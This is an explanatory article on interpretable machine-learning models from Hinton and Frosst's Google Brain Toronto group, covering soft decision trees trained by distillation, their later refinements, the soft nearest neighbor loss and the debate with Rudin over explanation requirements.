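# Google Brain Toronto's interpretable models: soft decision trees and neural additive models

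## The Toronto group and the case for models that can be read directly

The soft decision tree and the neural additive model are machine-learning models whose predictions a person can trace. Geoffrey Hinton, Nicholas Frosst and colleagues at Google Brain, then Google's deep-learning research division, published them between 2017 and 2021. A soft decision tree sends an input through a series of left-or-right choices until it arrives at a fixed answer, while a neural additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the input. In the same period, members of the group published a study of the soft nearest neighbor loss, a formula that measures how much the inner layers of a neural network mix examples of different classes.

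Both models are interpretable by design, which means people can see from their structure how the models reach each prediction, without a separate explanation. By contrast, even the people who build ordinary neural networks cannot follow their workings in detail. Interpretability matters most where a prediction affects someone's liberty or medical treatment.

### The group and its people

Google announced the Toronto lab in March 2017, together with $5 million for the Vector Institute, a new AI research centre in the city. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who had worked on neural networks for decades, led the research team. The team had ten members in 2018, according to the University of Toronto profile *How one U of T alumnus went from slinging drinks in undergrad*. Frosst, the subject of the profile, held a bachelor's degree in computer science and cognitive science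 and was Hinton's first employee at the lab. A later University of Toronto biography lists his research at the lab as capsule networks, adversarial examples and explainability. Capsule networks, which Frosst and Hinton developed with Sara Sabour, check whether the parts of an object agree, whereas a conventional network mostly adds up the parts it detects. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

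Frosst and Hinton have both since left Google. In 2019 Frosst founded Cohere, which supplies language models to businesses, with Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang. Hinton is one of Cohere's investors, according to the University of Toronto. CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research organisation, still described Frosst as Cohere's co-founder in July 2026. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton resigned in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He later said that he was 75 and had planned to retire anyway.

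The group has no known founding statement committing it to intelligible models. 9to5Google reported at the launch that the lab would work on the "biggest research challenges facing AI", and Frosst told the university in 2018 that the team did fundamental research to improve neural networks themselves. Any claim that the group had a programme on intelligible models is therefore an inference from its papers.

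### Why a neural network is hard to read

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on its examples. The bottom layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the top layer gives a probability for each class. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and they make the network hard to interpret.

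Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trace the problem first to distributed representations. A network spreads what it detects over many units, so a single unit rarely represents anything a person would name. One can see which pixels activate a unit in the first hidden layer and which classes a unit in the last hidden layer makes more likely, but a unit in a middle layer has no direct connection to either the pixels or the classes.

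The effect of a unit in a neural network depends on all the other units in its layer. Suppose a unit sends a signal of 1 to another unit that responds only when its total input exceeds 2. The signal changes nothing if the other units in the layer send a total of 0.5, but it triggers a response if they send 1.5. Anyone who studies the unit alone will miss this, because its contribution can change from one input to the next.

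Much of deep networks' reliability also comes from a very large number of weak statistical regularities. Hinton gave an extreme example in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a yes-or-no question where 300,000 faint clues point to "no" and 600,000 equally faint clues point to "yes". The answer is clearly "yes", but the only full explanation is the whole list of clues. Frosst and Hinton add that nothing in the network distinguishes clues that hold in the world from accidents of the training sample.

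They concluded that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a network's decisions through its individual hidden units. Much of the interpretability research of 2025 and 2026 pursues what they advised against. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on finding and altering components inside large language models. Many of those researchers also doubt that single neurons can explain a network's decisions, and use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' mixed activity into features that are easier to name.

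Frosst and Hinton instead changed the model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input. But trees usually generalise less well than networks, because the nodes near the bottom are trained on only a small fraction of the data. Frosst and Hinton therefore proposed using a trained network to train the tree.

### Explaining a model afterwards

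The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a model's behaviour after training. The explanation may not match what the model computes. A standard example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME works on any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

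Suppose a classifier has decided that a message comes from a newsgroup about atheism. LIME makes many altered copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a string of ones and zeros that records which words the copy keeps. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy differs more from the original message, so the fit is closest near that message. LIME also limits g to a few words and shows the user those words with their weights.

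The method can expose faults that an accuracy score alone does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a newsgroup classifier that was right on 94% of held-out messages, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

LIME's explanations are, at best, faithful only near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that features that matter for one input may not matter for the model as a whole. Frosst and Hinton object that every new region of inputs needs a new explanatory model, and that LIME describes the network through linear effects in a simplified version of the input.

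The Toronto group's soft decision tree is close to being a post-hoc explanation, since it learns by imitating a neural network. It is interpretable by design because it replaces the network and makes the predictions itself. If an organisation kept using the network and showed people the tree to explain it, the tree would be a post-hoc explanation, and wrong wherever the two disagreed. A simple form also doesn't guarantee a readable model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can be expected to comprehend a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute.

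### Distillation and soft targets

The teaching method is distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, to compress large models into small ones that need less computation to run. They treated a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from any particular set of weights. On that view, a quite different kind of model, such as a tree, can acquire that knowledge.

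An ordinary training label names the correct class and nothing else. A soft target gives a probability for every class. Take an image of a 3 that the teacher also finds somewhat like an 8, and for simplicity suppose that there are only three possible digits. The teacher first computes a raw score z for each digit, here 9 for the 3, 5 for the 8 and 0 for the 1. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

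qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature evens the probabilities out.

| Digit | Ordinary label | Soft target, T = 1 | Soft target, T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.07 |

With the ordinary label, 8 and 1 are equally wrong. The soft target also carries information about the image's shape, because it gives 8 a much higher probability than 1 when this particular 3 looks far more like an 8. Each class counts in the student's training penalty in proportion to its target probability, so raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 4 increases the weight of the 8 from 0.018 to 0.25.

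Hinton and colleagues measured the benefit on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained on ordinary labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's soft targets, it made 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single bias setting for that class, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities for 3 in the soft targets for other digits.

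### Hinton's objection to a duty to explain

In a December 2018 interview with WIRED, Hinton said that laws requiring AI systems to explain themselves would be a "complete disaster". He argued that people cannot explain most of their own decisions either, and that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. A year earlier, Alastair Sharp reported for Reuters on a Toronto event where Hinton told the audience that developers cannot tell regulators exactly how neural networks work, because the networks teach themselves.

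Hinton has kept to this view. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he gave the example of a writer choosing the next word in a sentence. The writer does not know why the word came to mind and can only make up a story afterwards that is probably part of the truth. In the 2024 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, he repeated that the effect of a neuron deep inside a network is extremely hard to determine, and he treated bias as something to measure. An examiner can freeze a system's weights and test it, whereas people behave differently when they notice they are being examined. He said the sensible target is a system considerably less biased than the one it replaces.

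The comparison with people supports distrust of explanations constructed after the event. It has less force against a model that is interpretable by design, such as a decision tree, where the path through the tree produces the answer. The comparison also leaves out what people owe one another. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants that doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain, but holds that respect for patients as autonomous agents requires giving them reasons for how others treat them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) lends Hinton's side some support, noting that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its output.

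Hinton's position is consistent with the papers. Frosst and Hinton recommend the soft decision tree for cases where an explanation is essential, and accept that it performs worse than the neural network used to train it. Someone can build such a tool and still oppose a law that would force everyone to use it. But the papers weaken the case for calling such a law a "disaster". If readable models exist, a company required to provide explanations could use one, and the harm would be the lost accuracy, which varies by task.

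### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that interpretable models usually lose no accuracy in high-stakes decisions. She calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful features such as age or number of past arrests. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

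Complexity causes problems of its own. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge who cannot see how the score is calculated may also fail to notice that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

Rudin does not consider post-hoc explanation a remedy, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model redundant. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs as the model may use different features. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so their model could use race to approximate the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

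She is also dissatisfied with the "right to an explanation" in European data protection law, but for almost the opposite reason to Hinton's. She thinks the law may require too little, because it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

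This proposal is closer to Hinton's than the rhetoric on either side suggests, because it would leave a black box in place wherever it performed better. The two sides still disagree about how often that happens and whether performance figures are enough to judge a model by. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that advertising and other low-stakes uses probably do not need interpretability, but they want it for self-driving cars, however reliable, so that someone can find the reason for a crash. Hinton argued in 2024 that it would be rational to accept self-driving cars that kill half as many people as ordinary ones.

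Rudin and colleagues also discuss the choice between an accurate robot surgeon that nobody understands and a less accurate human one. They answer that nobody would have to choose if someone built an interpretable robot that was just as good. They infer that this is possible because interpretable networks have matched black boxes on image benchmarks, although those tasks are quite different from surgery. The case is stronger for tabular data, where the two groups' work overlaps. *Neural Additive Models* (2020), whose authors include Hinton and Frosst, cites Rudin's essay.

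## How a soft decision tree is trained from a neural network

Frosst and Hinton presented the soft decision tree at a 2017 workshop on comprehensibility and explanation in AI. At each inner node, an ordinary decision tree tests one feature of the input, such as whether a patient is over 60, and sends the input left or right. These all-or-nothing tests rule out gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small changes to their weights. A tiny change to the age threshold usually leaves every decision the same, so it doesn't show which direction would reduce the errors. A soft decision tree replaces each test with a probability that changes smoothly.

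### From the input to a leaf

Each inner node i has a filter wᵢ, which holds one weight for every number in the input x, and a bias bᵢ. The node multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the results and the bias, and converts the total into the probability of going right:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. A larger inverse temperature β makes the node more decisive. For example, a total of 1 gives 0.73 when β is 1, but 0.99 when β is 5. Frosst and Hinton added β to avoid very soft decisions.

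The path probability of a leaf ℓ, written Pˡ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. The path probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every class k, which comes from learned numbers φ:

Qˡₖ = exp(φˡₖ) / Σⱼ exp(φˡⱼ)

Frosst and Hinton built on earlier tree designs, and their contribution was to train such a tree on a neural network's soft targets. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, classes soft decision trees as hierarchical mixtures of experts, a design that Jordan and Jacobs published in 1994. In a mixture of experts, several models each give an answer, and a separate part of the system weights their answers. Frosst and Hinton call their leaves "bigots" rather than experts because, after training, each leaf gives the same answer whatever the input. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020),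 in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, credit Suárez and Lutsko with an early version of a tree that gradient descent can train, in 1999.

### Two ways to read out a prediction

Suppose a tree with two levels of decisions receives an image that is either a 3 or an 8. The root sends it left with probability 0.8. The left node then splits 0.7 to 0.3 and the right node 0.6 to 0.4.

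| Leaf | Path probability | Leaf's probability for "3" | Leaf's probability for "8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Left, right | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right, left | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right, right | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The tree can use only the most likely leaf, which here gives "3" with probability 0.6. It can also average the predictions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. The average gives "8" a probability of 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the prediction changes to "8".

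Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but they used the most likely leaf because its prediction is much easier to explain. Their best MNIST tree had eight levels of decisions, and each filter had 784 weights, one for each pixel in the image. A reader must inspect 8 filters, or 6,272 weights, to follow one path through the tree. Explaining the average requires all 255 filters, or 199,920 weights, as well as the 256 leaves.

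The filters on a path show why that path was likely, but not why no other path was likelier. For example, if the root assigns 0.55 to the left branch and 0.45 to the right, and the left node splits evenly, each leaf on the left has a probability of 0.275. If the right node splits 0.9 to 0.1, one of its leaves has a probability of 0.405, so the likeliest leaf is on the less likely branch. Only a path probability above 0.5 shows that a path is the likeliest without checking the rest of the tree.

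### Training every node at once

Common methods for ordinary trees choose one split at a time. Frosst and Hinton instead fix the size of the tree first, and gradient descent then adjusts every filter, bias and leaf together. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the tree is. They print it as

L(x) = −log( Σₗ Pˡ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qˡₖ )

where Tₖ is the target probability for class k. This formula must contain a mistake. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the sum in the outer brackets is negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Their text describes something simpler, the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by the leaf's path probability:

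L(x) = −Σₗ Pˡ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qˡₖ

If the image in the example is a 3 and the target is the ordinary label, the most likely leaf has a cross-entropy of −log 0.6 = 0.51, and each of the others has −log 0.1 = 2.30. The weighted loss is 0.56 × 0.51 + 0.44 × 2.30 = 1.30. Training can reduce it by changing the leaves or by sending the image to a leaf with a lower loss. The average loss is 1.05 on the left of the root and 2.30 on the right, so gradient descent changes the root's filter to send similar images left more often.

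The size of that change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the node's probability of going right. This is 0.16 when p is 0.2, but only 0.001 when p is 0.001. A node that sends nearly everything one way therefore almost stops learning, and Frosst and Hinton found that their trees got stuck like this. They added a penalty for unequal use of the two branches. For each node they computed αᵢ, the average probability of going right, in which each image counts in proportion to its probability Pⁱ(x) of reaching the node:

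αᵢ = Σₓ Pⁱ(x) pᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pⁱ(x)

C = −λ Σᵢ [0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)]

The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a node that divides its images equally, 1.20 for a 90–10 split, and 2.31 for a 99–1 split. Because the penalty applies to the average over images, a node can still send each image almost entirely one way, provided that about half of them go each way.

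An equal split makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may need to separate two classes of very different sizes. Frosst and Hinton got better accuracy when they halved the penalty at each level, which leaves the lowest nodes of an eight-level tree with 1/128 of the root's penalty. Fewer images also reach the lower nodes in each training batch, so they estimated α there from a running average over more batches.

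### How much the tree gained from its teacher

The targets for the MNIST tree combined the true labels with the predictions of a convolutional network. The Connect4 dataset consists of positions from the board game Connect 4, and the task is to predict the game's final result. The Letter dataset contains numerical measurements of printed capital letters, and its teacher was an ensemble of networks.

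| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | – | – |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, distillation cut the tree's errors from 555 to 324, but the teacher made only 79. When the student was a smaller neural network, in Hinton's 2015 experiment, distillation closed about 90% of the gap in errors between student and teacher. The tree's form therefore seems to limit how much it can learn from a teacher. On Connect4, Frosst and Hinton don't report the teacher's accuracy, but their tree did better than an earlier 20-level tree trained by gradient descent, which reached 77.45%.

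Another kind of readable student also gained little from distillation on Letter. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, distilled neural networks into networks of Boolean operations such as AND and OR, which a person can trace back to conditions on the input. On Letter, the best of four versions of their method raised accuracy, averaged over the classes, from 72.63% to 75.46%, compared with 97.00% for the teacher. Two of the four did worse than no distillation. Across 20 datasets, the largest gain was 15.55 percentage points, on a liver-disease dataset, and there was no gain on a stroke dataset. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit because they use the best version for each dataset, chosen after the test.

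Soft trees have also done reasonably well on medical records. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, reimplemented the model and tested it on seven clinical datasets, measuring AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Soft trees with three levels averaged 0.87, compared with 0.83 for ordinary trees of the same depth and 0.89 for random forests, which combine many trees. But they did no better than logistic regression, which averaged 0.88 and is simpler and easier to read, with only one weight per feature.

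### What the filters show

When the inputs are images, each filter has one weight per pixel, so a reader can view it as an image. Frosst and Hinton illustrated this with a four-level MNIST tree. At one of its lowest nodes, the only likely digits were 3 and 8, and the filter responded to two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. They interpreted the first filter in the Connect4 tree as separating games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, and concluded that these are two distinct types of game.

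These interpretations are plausible, but Frosst and Hinton were interpreting their own trees and ran no user study. The illustrated MNIST tree also had half as many levels as the one that reached 96.76% accuracy.

The approach depends on inputs that make sense as pictures, and the authors say they focused on such data for visualisation. On a table of unrelated measurements, a filter is only a list of weights. Marton considers soft trees less interpretable than ordinary ones, especially at individual splits, because people struggle to understand explanations with more than three dimensions.

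One remedy is to train the splits to rely on fewer features. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, computes each feature's share ρ of the total weight at a node, ignoring signs. With d features, the concentration of the node is

C = (Σρ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

Concentration is 0 when all the features have equal weight and 1 when a single feature has all the weight. Yang adds a penalty for low concentration to the training loss. Yang also reports the effective number of features per split, 1/Σρ², which is 10 for a node that weighs ten features equally and ignores the rest.

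| Dataset | Features | Effective features per split, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 8.94 → 1.54 | 100.0% → 93.9% |
| Digits | 64 | 45.28 → 9.06 | 92.3% → 94.6% |

The drop in accuracy on Wine is about two extra mistakes on a test set of 36 wines, so the drop appears small on both datasets. But nine pixels per split is still a lot to consider at once. Yang's trees also average over all their leaves, so fully explaining a Digits prediction involves 63 splits, even if each one is simple.

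Even a split on two features can be misread. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) trained a soft tree to plan the upkeep of steel bridge girders and reduced it to a single rule. The rule is to repair when 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0 and do lighter maintenance otherwise, where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the girders in the best and second-best condition. They suggest that maintenance may be enough when s₁ is larger than s₂. But if 50% of the girders are in the best condition and 40% in the second-best, the formula gives −1.29, which means repair. The choice depends almost entirely on whether s₁ is above roughly 70%.

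### From soft trees to hard ones

Soft routing also makes the tree harder to interpret, because every input reaches every leaf with some probability. Using only the most likely leaf makes a single prediction easier to explain, but Marton points out that it doesn't help anyone understand the tree as a whole. Several researchers have therefore turned soft trees into hard ones, in which each input follows one path.

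Silva and colleagues converted soft trees into ordinary decision trees in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. They first trained the soft trees directly on the rewards, without a teacher. At each node they then kept only the feature with the largest weight, rescaled the threshold to match, and replaced the probability with a yes-or-no test. Each leaf kept a single action. In a simulation where the system must balance a pole on a moving cart, the conversion lowered the average reward only from 500 to 499.5. In a simulated moon landing, the average fell from 97.9 to −88.

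They also ran a user study, which the 2017 paper lacked. Each of 15 participants received a hard tree, a list of rules and a small neural network, all for the cart-pole task, and worked out what each model would do in five situations. Participants rated the tree and the list as easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished faster with them. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make it less frustrating, and participants who later saw the full version said they would have given up on it. But the study tested hard trees with one feature per split, so it doesn't show that people can read a soft tree's filters.

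The loss from conversion can be severe. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared SYMPOL, their own method for training a hard tree from the start, with soft trees before and after conversion. A SYMPOL tree makes every decision using yes-or-no tests on single features. The method ignores the rounding to yes or no when computing updates to the tree, so that gradient descent has a slope to follow. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

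| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Soft tree made hard | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −77 | −205 | −80 |
| Moon landing | 241 | −124 | −221 | −57 |
| Mountain car | 95 | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

SYMPOL matched or came close to the network on three tasks, but did worse on the pendulum and far worse on the moon landing. After redundant branches were removed, its trees averaged about 50 nodes, which was small enough to reveal a fault in one agent. The agent was trained to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it earned high rewards. Its tree showed that it was only following the wall and staying out of the lava, and had never learned to look for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck.

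Converting a soft tree to a hard one can also preserve most of its accuracy if training has already made it nearly hard. Moayyedi and Yang gradually lowered the temperature, the inverse of Frosst and Hinton's β, from 1 to 0.01 during training. On an artificial test problem, conversion reduced accuracy from 91.85% to 91.80% with this method, compared with a drop from 90.35% to 83.10% when the temperature stayed at 1. Their bridge rule came from a soft tree with about a thousand inner nodes, and the rule's simulated long-term costs were only 3.5% higher than a neural network's. Unlike Silva and colleagues, they let each split keep several features, so their result is stronger evidence for hard routing than for single-feature tests.

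For some tasks, the soft stage may be unnecessary. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that both soft and ordinary hard trees, distilled from the same cart-pole network, matched its performance. But hard trees can also grow too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees with 15 levels had about 1,800 inner nodes each. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut a tree for a moon-landing task from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. They use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, and say only user studies can show whether it is a good one.

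### The tree and its teacher

A distilled tree can explain its teacher only where the two agree. The MNIST tree made 245 more errors than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on at least that many test images. On the Letter dataset, the difference in accuracy means they disagreed on at least 15% of the test cases.

Closer imitation is hard to guarantee. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that controls the connections in a power grid into a hard tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 much larger trees agreed with the network in only 63.3%. The tree might still control the grid well in the remaining states, since another action could be just as good, but it would be wrong about the network's choice more than a fifth of the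 time.

*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) identifies conditions under which a tree could describe its teacher exactly. The network must already compute a decision tree implicitly, and a weighted sum of its internal activity must indicate whether an input has reached any given node of that tree. An algorithm can then recover the tree efficiently, at least when the inputs are random strings of zeros and ones. It needs the network's internal activity, whereas Frosst and Hinton used only the outputs. Boix-Adserà extracted trees from networks trained to compute decision trees, but most networks are not trained to do this, and many learn functions that no small tree can represent.

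## Measuring how hidden layers mix the classes: the soft nearest neighbor loss

*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) measured how ordinary neural networks arrange the classes in their hidden layers, then changed that arrangement through training. The Toronto group's study kept the network instead of replacing it with a readable model such as a soft decision tree. It is relevant to interpretability because people can check a prediction against the training examples that the hidden layers place nearest to the new input. This check worked better in networks trained to mix the classes in their hidden layers.

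### The formula and its origin

A hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, or a point in a high-dimensional space. Entanglement is how close points of different classes are to each other, compared with points of the same class. When entanglement is low, an image's nearest neighbours mostly share its class.

The formula for measuring entanglement comes from Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2007), in *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure*. They extended a method by Goldberger, Hinton and colleagues (2004) from linear transformations to neural networks. Their network turned each MNIST digit into a code of 30 numbers and gave digits of the same class similar codes. Classifying each test digit by the three training digits with the nearest codes gave an error rate of 1.00%.

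Imagine picking a neighbour for each point at random, with nearby points much more likely to be picked. The soft nearest neighbor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neighbour has the same class, averaged over a batch of b points:

L = −(1/b) Σᵢ log( Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

Here j runs over the other points in the same class as point i, k runs over all points except i, and T is a temperature. A high loss means high entanglement.

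As an example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 4, with T = 1. If their labels are A, A, B, B, the probability of sampling the other A as the neighbor of the point at 1 is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁹) = 0.952, which gives a loss of 0.049. The point at 0 has a loss of only 0.0003, because both Bs are further away. By symmetry, the two Bs have the same losses as the two As, so the average is about 0.025. If the labels are A, B, A, B, each point is 3 away from the only other point in its class and 1 away from a point in the other class, so the average loss is about 8.0.

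Salakhutdinov and Hinton also tried a version without the logarithm, which worked slightly better for them. They suspected that the logarithm penalises a point too heavily when it lies far from the rest of its class. Frosst and colleagues kept the logarithm and added the temperature. They also applied the loss to all the hidden layers, whereas Salakhutdinov and Hinton had applied it only to the final code of their 2007 network.

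The temperature controls how much distant points count. At a low temperature, only the closest neighbours affect the loss. At a very high one, every other point is almost equally likely to be picked, so both labellings in the example approach a loss of log 3 = 1.10. Frosst and colleagues defined entanglement as the lowest loss at any temperature, so they didn't have to choose one, and searched for it by gradient descent. (Their formula uses "arg min", which would give the best temperature instead of the lowest loss.) The loss for A, A, B, B approaches its lowest value, 0, as the temperature falls, while the loss for A, B, A, B approaches its lowest value, 1.10, as the temperature rises. Stretching or shrinking the whole arrangement doesn't change its entanglement.

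### Comparison with the triplet loss

The triplet loss is an older way to compare distances within and between classes. For each point, it takes one example of the same class and one of a different class, and computes

max(0, d² to the same class − d² to the other class + margin)

The result depends on the choice of examples. With the labels A, B, A, B and a margin of 1, the point at 0 has a loss of 9 − 1 + 1 = 9 if the other-class example is at 1, but a loss of 0 if it is at 4. The soft nearest neighbor loss uses every point in the batch.

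In a two-dimensional test with four classes, minimising either the soft nearest neighbor loss or the triplet loss separated the classes. The soft nearest neighbor loss did not force each class into a single cluster, since a point needs only some points from its own class nearby. A class could therefore keep two separate groups, such as straight and curly 2s. Maximising the triplet loss crowded the points around a circle, whereas maximising the soft nearest neighbor loss spread them over the whole space.

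### What happens during ordinary training

Frosst and colleagues measured entanglement in a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the last block of layers, entanglement first fell sharply in every layer. It then rose in all the layers except the final one, where it kept falling. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers learn features that several classes share, and that the final layer separates the classes.

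A smaller network trained on MNIST did not show this pattern. The loss fell in every layer, probably because the digits are already easier to separate in the original images.

The same measure can compare real images with generated ones, with "real" and "generated" as the two classes. Frosst and colleagues trained an image generator to entangle its output with real MNIST digits, and it produced digits that were varied and realistic, though rather smooth. The method failed on CIFAR-10, most likely because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar the contents of two photographs are.

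### Rewarding entanglement

If hidden layers mix the classes on their own, encouraging them to do so might help. Frosst and colleagues trained networks to minimise

total loss = cross-entropy + α × (sum of the soft nearest neighbor losses of the hidden layers)

with α below zero, so that more entanglement lowers the total. The cross-entropy term still requires the final layer to tell the classes apart. The two aims can coexist because they apply to different layers. A hidden layer might group digits by slant or thickness, for example, if later layers can still recover the class.

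| Dataset | Runs | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.82% | 99.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | 4 | 90.25% | 91.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.71% | 89.90% |

On MNIST, this cut the average errors per 10,000 images from 118 to 84. The CIFAR-10 average is the most dependable because it covers 100 runs, but it shows a gain of only about 19 correctly classified images per 10,000. The preprint's averages for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, must be a copying error, because they repeat the CIFAR-10 figures and are higher than the best individual runs (87.63% with ordinary training and 88.81% with entanglement).

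Frosst and colleagues also ran an automatic search over positive and negative values of α on CIFAR-10, and it settled on large negative ones. On SVHN, the entangled network began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later than the ordinary one, and overfit less severely. These results support their view that entanglement acts as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. But they left out other regularisers to study this one alone, so the gains might shrink in a network that already uses them. The preprint of *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* has "improved generalization" in its abstract, while the abstract in the conference proceedings has "marginally improved generalization", which fits the figures better.

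### Checking a prediction against its neighbours

The stronger case for entanglement concerns Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method Papernot and McDaniel (2018) designed to show how well the training data support a prediction. It runs a new image through a trained network and finds the 75 training images with the most similar output at each layer. A four-layer network therefore gives 300 neighbours. For each possible class, the method counts the neighbours with a different label.

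The method then compares each count with those for a calibration set of labelled images held back from training. Suppose 60 of the 300 neighbours of a new image are not 3s. If 150 of 750 calibration images each had at least 60 neighbours from other classes, class 3 gets a score of 150/750 = 0.2. It predicts the class with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility.

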